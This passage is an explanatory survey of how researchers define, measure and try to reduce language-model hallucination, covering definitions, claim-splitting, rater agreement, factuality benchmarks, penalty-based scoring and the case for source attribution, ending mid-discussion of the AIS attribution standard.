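# Factuality, Attribution and Human Disagreement in Reducing LLM Hallucination

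## What counts as a hallucination and how it is counted

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that no source supports. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word, and they can write a wrong date as fluently as a right one. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including making models say true things (factuality), limiting them to what an identified source supports (attribution), and having them report where sources or people disagree instead of picking one answer. How well any of these works depends on what counts as a hallucination, which researchers have not settled.

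Take the question "When was the University of Warsaw founded?" The University of Warsaw gives the date in its official history: Tsar Alexander I issued the founding decree on 19 November 1816. There are other candidates. The law school that became one of its faculties dates from 1808, and the university opened in 1818. But it celebrated its 200th anniversary in 2016, so 1816 can stand as the truth here. Now suppose that a chatbot searches the web, answers with a year and cites one page. It might answer:

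- 1816, citing the university's history page. This is true, and the page supports it.
- 1816, citing a campus map with no founding date on it. This is true, but the page does not support it.
- 1915, citing a travel guide whose writer mistook the university's reopening in that year, with Polish as the teaching language, for its founding. This is false, but the page supports it.
- 1840, citing the campus map. This is false, and the page does not support it.

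A page supports a claim if it is correct to say "according to this page, the claim holds", a phrase researchers have since built into a formal test. No definition counts the 1816 from the history page as a hallucination, and nearly all count the 1840 as one. Definitions differ on the 1816 with the campus map and the 1915 from the travel guide.

### From unfaithful summaries to false answers

The term "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision, where it had a more positive sense. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to work on sharpening low-resolution images, in which a program fills in plausible detail. Researchers in machine translation then used it for a failure, a translation with no connection to the source sentence. Translation and summarisation both start from a text, so researchers can check the output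 against that text without asking whether the text itself is true.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, say that a summary contains a hallucination if it has a span of words that the input document does not support. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four summaries by models and one by a journalist, and had three trained annotators check every summary. The annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. One article covered the race for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary and the journalist's both added "2016", which was correct but still counted as a hallucination because the article did not support it. Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination and were willing to accept such additions where they made a better summary. Few additions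 would qualify, though, since over 90% of the material that models added from outside the document was wrong.

The literature calls that outside material extrinsic hallucination. Most later work repeats Ji and colleagues' definitions of the term and its opposite. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source can neither support nor contradict. In their example, an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary that dates the approval to 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. The same article mentions that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun but doesn't mention China. A summary that says China has started trials is an extrinsic hallucination, though it may well be true. The 1816 and the 1840 are both extrinsic when checked against the campus map, so the label alone can't be used to decide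 which one to believe.

This definition is hard to apply to chatbots, because someone who types in a question about Warsaw supplies no document for the answer to be unfaithful to. In 2022 Ji and colleagues found that question answering had no standard definition yet, and that most work in the area treated world knowledge as the "source". Hallucination then becomes a matter of truth rather than faithfulness to a text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this newer meaning without comment, defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". On this definition the 1915 is a hallucination, even though the chatbot copied its page faithfully, and the 1816 with the useless citation is not. Both classifications are reversed under the summarisation definition.

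*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a news text misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the text but false, and correcting the title makes the summary true but unfaithful. A developer therefore has to decide whether the system should put faithfulness or truth first.

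Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it must, because "I'm not sure, but maybe 1915" gives the reader a reason to check that a flat "1915" does not. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

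### Checking against the training data

In *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard test for models) from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to take truth out of the definition of hallucination again. Their main reason is that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, and the facts themselves change. Hallucination, they argue, can be judged against text within the system, either the input the model received or the text it learned from. They also give the practical reason that the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while connecting it to a search engine gives it new knowledge.

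So they keep the two old terms but redefine them. Intrinsic hallucination is inconsistency with the input, and extrinsic hallucination is inconsistency with the training data. An answer that agrees with the training data but is false is a factual error, not a hallucination. On this view, the widely used TruthfulQA is a factuality test, because the mistakes it catches are human falsehoods that models learned in training.

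| Definition of hallucination | 1816, history page | 1816, campus map | 1915, travel guide | 1840, campus map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input document does not support it | no | yes | no | yes |
| It is plausible but false | no | no | yes | yes |
| It is false, and the model expressed no doubt | no | no | yes | yes |
| It is inconsistent with the input or the training data | no | unclear | no | yes |

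The "unclear" comes from the wording in *HalluLens*. *HalluLens* counts content that the input does not support as intrinsic hallucination in one sentence, but in another it says that content the input neither supports nor refutes should be checked against the training data, which surely includes 1816.

A bigger difficulty with the proposal is that outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get round this by writing their questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia. This is reasonable for a test, but it helps less with an arbitrary answer in daily use, because the model may also have learned from mistaken pages elsewhere on the web, such as travel guides. They also don't count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contain some evidence for it. Under a strict reading of that rule, 1915 would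 not be a hallucination if even one bad page in the training data supported it.

### The same error under different schemes

Definitions of hallucination conflict even when the input is short and undisputed. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) shows this with a program that turns data into sentences. Given data that describe a place as a cheap Italian restaurant, the program writes either "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" or "x is a veggie restaurant".

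Under a scheme by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner, an output contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from it. The Norwegian and veggie sentences both count as hallucination plus omission, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the data. The intrinsic/extrinsic scheme separates them, but it groups "x is a veggie restaurant" with "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which keeps everything in the data and adds one detail. A third scheme, by Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter, sorts errors by the kind of word that is wrong (a number, a name, some other word) and has no obvious place for the Norwegian restaurant. These problems matter because the errors carry different risks for readers.

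Van Deemter repairs the schemes by using logic to check whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. If both hold, the input and output match. If only the first holds, the output is too weak, and if only the second holds, it is too strong. If neither holds, the two either contradict each other or are independent. This method works in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. An open question gives the program no such input, so one would have to judge whether the output is true. Van Deemter points out that it is unclear who could judge this for a political essay.

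He also considers treating all the data behind a model's answer as its input, which is close to what *HalluLens* later did. Those data will tend to contain contradictions, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Every answer would then count as supported, so this approach requires a logic other than classical logic.

### A definition with a blank for the reference

If each definition is a different choice of what to check against, one can write a single definition and leave the choice blank. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, do this. Whoever wants to count hallucinations has to specify four things:

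1. A reference world. Formally, this is a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which combinations are admissible. In practice it can be a news article, a database, a position in chess or the real world.
2. A view function, which picks out what the model can see of that world. A summariser sees the whole article. A chatbot that answers from memory sees nothing.
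3. A conflict policy, which settles which source prevails when sources disagree.
4. A truth function, which takes a claim and returns true, false or unknown, given the reference and the policy.

Let C(y) be the set of claims in an answer y to an input x. The answer contains a hallucination exactly when T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

Their opening example shows why the blank matters. A model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. If the reference is the passage, which the model can see in full, and no outside knowledge may override it, then "Holmes has no real address" is false because the passage gives an address, and "Holmes is a fictional character" is unknown. One false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination. If the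 reference is instead the real world, and it overrides the passage, both claims are true and the same answer is not a hallucination. The answer "221B Baker Street" would be correct when judged against the passage but false when judged against the real world.

Liu and colleagues present this as covering the earlier definitions, and it mostly does, but extrinsic hallucination is an awkward case. If the campus map is the reference for the founding dates 1816 and 1840, both claims come out unknown because the map gives no founding date, and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. The summarisation researchers would have counted both. Adding a rule that whatever the reference omits is false would make both count, but that rule is odd for a campus map. The paper uses a rule of this type more naturally in another example, where an agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that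 has none, and the page's code is stipulated to be the complete list of buttons.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not provide the reference itself. No single complete reference exists for questions about the world at large, so someone has to build one for the task, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures consistency with that text rather than truth. Liu and colleagues also concede that the rule for conflicts may be subjective, and ask only that researchers write both choices down. Synthetic test worlds, like a chess game, avoid the problem because their makers know every fact in them. But even for a fact like the founding of a university, and more so for a contested question in medicine or politics, the definition does not settle who is entitled to make these choices.

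### From single claims to a rate

Real answers contain many claims, so most counting methods first use a program, usually another language model, to split the answer into claims. A verifier, also usually a language model, then compares each claim with the reference and labels it. The hallucination rate is the share of claims with bad labels. Suppose a chatbot writes that Alexander I founded the University of Warsaw in 1816 and that it opened in 1915 with five faculties. That makes four claims: the founder, the founding year, the opening year and the number of faculties. Only the opening year is wrong, so the rate is 25%. If the program had treated the opening year and the number of faculties as one claim, the rate would have been 33%.

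Two models can rank differently depending on whether their error rates are calculated per claim or per response. OpenAI has published both rates for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing. Its model o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong, slightly less than GPT-4o's 12.9%, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o.

The hallucination rate also depends on how one counts abstentions, where a model declines to answer. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Dividing the wrong answers by all questions gives a hallucination rate of 26%. Bang and colleagues divide by the questions that a model attempted, which would give 54%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *All evaluations*, divides by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions,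 which would give 33%. Each rate has its use, but a model that rarely answers can still have a low one. In the *HalluLens* results, Llama-3.1-405B was wrong on 27% of the Wikipedia questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 45%. But Llama declined more than half of the questions, and GPT-4o correctly answered 53% of all the questions, compared with Llama's 32%.

All of these figures assume that the labels are right. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* by having GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model split the answers into claims and checked each one against the five closest passages in European guidelines. Over repeated runs, it flagged 606 claims as refuted. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the genuine errors.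 Only 284 were true hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines and had been flagged by mistake, 50 were correct according to an outside source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. As in the Sherlock Holmes example, those last 87 claims were right according to one source but not another.

### Agreement beyond chance

A common check on labels is to have two raters, people or programs, label the same claims and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is very common, because two raters who both say "supported" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

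kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree by chance, given only their label frequencies. Suppose two raters label 100 claims and agree on 90. If each calls half the claims supported, they would both say "supported" by chance 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, and both say "unsupported" another 25%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

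If each rater instead calls 90 of the 100 claims supported and they still agree on 90, expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The raters agree on 85 supported claims and only 5 unsupported ones, so half of the 10 claims each rater flagged were passed by the other. Kappa is low because the raters agree poorly on the flagged claims, which are the ones that matter for finding hallucinations. This imbalance is usual, since most claims in most answers are supported.

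Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for more than two raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. With two raters and two labels, it gives almost the same number as kappa.

In the cardiology study, a second, stronger model re-judged 906 of the verifier's decisions and agreed with 74.2% of them. Given how often each model used each label, about 48% agreement would be expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.505, which is conventionally considered moderate. Agreement does not show that the decisions were correct, since both models can make the same mistake. For example, the second model also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted.

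## The case for making models say true things

The central argument for factuality is that people ask questions so that they can act on the answers, and whether they act well depends on the facts. A patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine can be harmed even if a website recommended that dose. Someone who asks when the University of Warsaw was founded usually wants the actual year, not the year some web page gives. If a chatbot answers 1915 and accurately cites a travel guide, the person still comes away with a false belief. The citation may even do harm by making the answer look checked.

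*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is an early statement of this position. It starts from the fact that an AI system selects each statement from many it could make. If the system's job is to sell products and truth is not one of its criteria, it will tend to select whatever sells, and a single system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. Requiring it to cite sources would do little to prevent this, because a seller can find a web page that praises almost any product.

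Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. They want standards for AI to start with truthfulness. Checking truthfulness only requires finding out whether a statement is true, while checking honesty requires knowing what a machine believes, or even what it means for a machine to believe something. A system that gains by saying something false can also pass an honesty test by coming to believe the falsehood.

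No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The 1915 date would probably qualify, since a chatbot that can search the web can find the university's own history page, but a date that every surviving record gets wrong would not. If systems met such a standard, people would avoid some deceptions and have good reason to trust what the systems say. Without it, a reader who can't tell a system's true statements from its false ones has to doubt them all and loses the benefit of the true ones.

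### Questions with one answer

A standard of this kind requires measuring how often a model is right, and the simplest way is a quiz. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, presented SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). For each question, one annotator wrote the question and answer and linked to a web page that supports the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites. To make the quiz hard, they also required that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models be wrong.

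Every SimpleQA question must have "a single, indisputable answer" that does not change over time. Annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would be right. They had to ask which city or which company. "When was the University of Warsaw founded?" would fail because questions must use "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and because 1808 and 1818 are both defensible answers. "In what year did Alexander I issue the decree founding the University of Warsaw?" would pass.

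The rule makes marking easy. A language model compares each response with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the researchers read 300 marked responses, they disagreed with only two marks. But the rule excludes much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether a treatment works, why a war began, who holds an office today, and anything good sources disagree about. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers.

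Some questions with disputed answers still got through. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8% had a real problem. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the set to 1,000 questions. Many of the removed questions were near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) or relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. Haas and colleagues then compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed, even though two annotators had agreed on every answer. The share is probably lower in SimpleQA as a whole, because the earlier cuts tended to keep questions that leading models got wrong, and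 models often seem to get a question wrong when its answer key is disputable. For questions with numerical answers, Haas and colleagues replaced the exact figure with a range, so any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 is correct.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single mark for the whole text is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, score biographies in four steps:

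1. Ask the model for the biography of a person who has a Wikipedia page, and set the response aside if the model declines.
2. Split the response into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
3. Compare each atomic fact with English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts, including the irrelevant ones.

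The model's FActScore is the average over all its responses. Human annotators first scored biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography, and Min and colleagues then built a program that estimates the same score. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, and its score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. The search-based chatbot Perplexity scored 71%, although it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page.

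FActScore measures precision, the share of what a model wrote that is supported. A model can therefore do well by writing a single safe sentence. SAFE, a method that Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, also takes into account how much the model wrote, and it works on topics other than biography. A language model splits the response into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone (replacing "he" with a name, for example) and removes those irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google for evidence on each remaining claim and labels the claim. If a response has T claims, of which S are supported, then:

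precision P = S / T

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

In F1@K, K is the number of supported claims the evaluator expects in a full answer. Suppose K is 40. A response with 24 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, so it scores 0.69. A cautious response with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.125, so it scores 0.22.

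Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object that FActScore and SAFE treat everything in a text as a checkable claim. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" from real texts. In their method, VeriScore, a language model reads each sentence together with its neighbours and extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could settle, skipping advice, opinion and fiction. It uses the neighbouring sentences to fill in names as it extracts, so there is no separate rewriting step. The program then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model reads up to ten results and labels the claim supported only if they support every part of it. The final score is again F1@K, with K set to the median number of claims per response across all the models tested. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

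All three scores are rates per claim, so they depend on how the text is split into claims. From a sentence praising Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports only the first two, the sentence scores 50%, but it would score zero if it were counted as one claim.

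People also split text differently. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, compared how two people and seven language models divided three German administrative documents into atomic facts. All had detailed guidelines that had been revised several times, but agreement still varied widely, both between the people and between the models. They differed most over how finely to divide sentences containing "and" or "if". For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" could count as one fact or two. The study is small, and Schmidt and colleagues think better guidelines could help. For now, scores are comparable only if the same program split all the texts, and a score such as "58% factual" means little if readers don't know which program was used.

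### What a wrong answer should cost

How a test awards points can also affect how often models say false things. Most tests report accuracy, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". OpenAI argued in 2025 that this is a main reason hallucinations persist, because developers choose between models and training methods by their scores on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

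Better training data would not remove the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained only to predict text has an error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that is at least roughly the share of those facts appearing exactly once in its training data. This holds even if everything in the data is true. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to decline these questions, but a test that scores only accuracy penalises it for doing so.

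Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence threshold t, one sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives:

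L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it is only 70% sure, it expects to lose 0.2 points (0.7 − 0.3 × 3) and should abstain. At exactly 75%, it makes no difference. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

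The penalty can change which model looks best. The table below applies it to results Wei and colleagues published for three models from 2024. The last three columns show points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 42.7 | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.2 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
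| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 28.9 | −7.2 | −79.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last if errors carry no penalty and first if each one loses three points. With either penalty, all three models would have scored higher by answering no questions. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had told the models that errors would lose points.

SimpleQA's own summary score, the F-score, does less to discourage guessing. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With C correct answers, N questions and A attempts, it equals 2C / (N + A). One more guess raises the score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised it on average. Wei and colleagues acknowledge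 this kind of loophole and suggest a fixed penalty instead.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty for errors makes a difference, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. This method reduced errors but lowered all four models' accuracy, GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. But without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still answering too often even though the question stated the penalty. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and these tests do not show whether a model can judge that for itself.

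### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test, dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

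A model with a high hallucination rate does not necessarily make more false statements, because the rate is measured only over the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other ten makes about six errors. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the other 60 makes about seven.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Google's FACTS suite, which averages the results of four factuality tests into one "FACTS Score". The Parametric test measures recall from memory, the Search test covers answers found with a search tool, and the Multimodal test covers answers about images. The Grounding test checks whether a long response stays within a document given to the model. The table gives percentages for four of the fifteen models in the first results.

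| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same FACTS Score, but o3 is far better at recall and Claude is far better at staying within a document. Part of Claude's low recall score may come from abstaining, which accuracy does not reward. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher FACTS Score than its predecessor but does worse on Grounding. Recalling facts and staying within a document are different abilities, and they can conflict, as with the misprinted title of Taylor Swift's album.

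Cheng and colleagues recognise the difference and recommend looking at the four parts separately, but they call all of them factuality. Others also use the word this broadly. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, lists both SimpleQA Verified and a test of whether answers stay within a given document under "Factuality". Anyone who reads that a model has become more factual therefore needs to ask whether it recalls more facts correctly or follows its source more faithfully.

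When models recall facts, their remaining errors may not come mainly from missing knowledge. In the Google Research study *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. Some questions gave the model a context like the original article and had it complete the fact. If it could, the researchers counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model. Other questions asked for the fact directly, in different wordings and in both directions (what is A, and which thing is B). The researchers counted the model as able to recall a fact only if it got these right as well.

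Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they still failed on 11–12%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, but 5–15% of those they had not encoded. Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, though models had encoded them almost as often.

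This is encouraging, since models may be able to give many more correct answers without learning anything new. The encoding figures may be somewhat high, because the surrounding text can also help a model guess. They also apply to facts from Wikipedia, which other websites often repeat. The birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof are a harder case, because they appear only once in the training data.

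### Training for factuality

Researchers have also tried to train models directly to be more factual, and many report success. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) tested five such methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The first two train a model on answers that researchers collected and rated in advance. The other three use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's answers during training.

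Amatya and colleagues rebuilt each method as its inventors had described it. They then applied all five to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. They scored the long answers with VeriScore.

None of the published results held up in full, and no method made the model substantially more factual on the common tests. FAITH and FactGRPO lowered its TruthfulQA score by about 25 and 18 percentage points, respectively. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers shrank to a single short sentence and averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with the original model's 12. The only other significant gain came from FactGRPO, which raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017 after irrelevant claims were removed.

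Amatya and colleagues blame the rewards, which favour length, brevity or a particular format more than truth. FactGRPO, for instance, rewards any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question, and 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such filler. But other methods' long answers contained filler about as often, so the reward may have failed to remove it rather than caused it.

FLAME made the model abstain more often on SimpleQA, on 85% of questions instead of 81%. Wrong answers fell from 15.4% of questions to 11.7%, while the share of correct answers barely changed at about 3%, so FLAME improved the results only if errors are penalized. This difference is small and may not mean much, because the study trained each method only once. The study also used one small model and less computing power than the original experiments. It gives reason to doubt the published gains, but larger models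 with longer training might still benefit.

### Truth or support by a corpus

Critics can object that most of these tests measure whether a claim has support in texts the evaluator chose, such as Wikipedia or the top Google results, rather than whether it is true. Min and colleagues say that they ask whether a given source supports an atomic fact "instead of whether an atomic fact is globally true or false". On this view, factuality is a kind of attribution in which the evaluator, not the reader, decides which source to trust.

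Factuality scores depend heavily on the corpus used to check the claims. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the claims in the model-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Changing the corpus moved the scores more than changing the training method did, and the researchers conclude that such scores are "mere proxies for factuality".

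Many of the claims that these methods count as errors may also be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted only nine, left at least part of another 128 unsettled, and both supported and contradicted some part of the other seven. VeriScore counts the last three groups, 144 claims in all, as unsupported. But only 6% of those 144 conflicted outright with the evidence, and the rest could be true claims about which the search found too little.

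Errors in the corpus can also go unnoticed. Every answer in the Parametric part of FACTS must be supported by Wikipedia, which Cheng and colleagues chose because models have almost certainly trained on it. If Wikipedia gives a wrong date and a model has memorised it, the model gets a point for repeating it.

Defenders of factuality can reply that a good corpus is evidence of truth, and that all inquiry relies on evidence. Records are the only way to check that a university was founded in 1816, for example. Evaluators also treat their sources as fallible. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage saying that a film producer had won several awards for one film, while a Wikipedia table listed only one award. They judged the passage wrong because the news article it cited did not support it. Haas and colleagues corrected answers in SimpleQA for similar reasons. These judgments would not make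 sense if truth meant only support by the chosen corpus.

This reply works better for some results than for others. A claim that a reliable encyclopedia supports is probably true, but a claim's absence from the encyclopedia is only weak evidence against it, especially when the subject is obscure. A human audit in Amatya and colleagues' study likewise found VeriScore far more reliable when it accepted claims than when it rejected them. A score of 58% supported therefore does not mean that the other 42% of claims are false. The difference between unsupported and false matters less for ranking models on the same questions, provided they write about equally well-documented subjects.

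The reply is weakest where good sources conflict, and the tests offer little help there. SimpleQA excludes disputed questions, SimpleQA Verified removed more of them, and FActScore assumes that its corpus does not contradict itself. A high score is evidence that a model tells the truth about settled matters. To judge its answers on contested matters, someone would have to decide which sources count. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that governments or other political interests could capture any official judge of truth and use it for propaganda or censorship, or that it could entrench today's mistakes. They therefore wanted rules that target only egregious falsehoods and leave AI systems free to propose unconventional views.

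## The case for making models say what a source supports

Supporters of attribution would let readers decide which sources to trust. If a chatbot writes "1816" and links to the University of Warsaw's history page, anyone can open the page and look for the year. Checking whether 1816 is correct takes more work, because the page could be wrong. Few patients could find out for themselves whether a drug prevents strokes, but many could check whether a cited page says it does.

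Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, call attribution a more realistic way to reduce hallucinations because it avoids having to determine directly whether a statement is true, which they think is hard for all but the most basic queries. Developers and users can instead see where an answer may have come from and judge its reliability themselves.

This argument holds even if truth can be known. People have good reasons to trust different sources, and a doctor who follows European guidelines may need a different answer from one who follows American guidelines. A chatbot that names the guideline can serve both doctors, and when the guideline changes, they can tell that the answer is out of date. No company or government has to decide what is true, so there is no need for the official judge of truth that Evans and colleagues feared. Even the false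 founding date of 1915 does less harm with its citation, because the reader can see that it comes from a travel guide. These benefits depend on readers looking at the citations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that checking them by hand is a considerable burden.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines support as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). AIS takes the source as given and leaves its quality to a separate measure, so it does not judge absolute factuality.

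The definition starts with standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can interpret knowing only when they were uttered. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is one. "He was 25 years old" is not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and neither is "George Harrison was 25 years old", because the reader can't tell when he was that age. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" does qualify, but its truth depends on when it is uttered. Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

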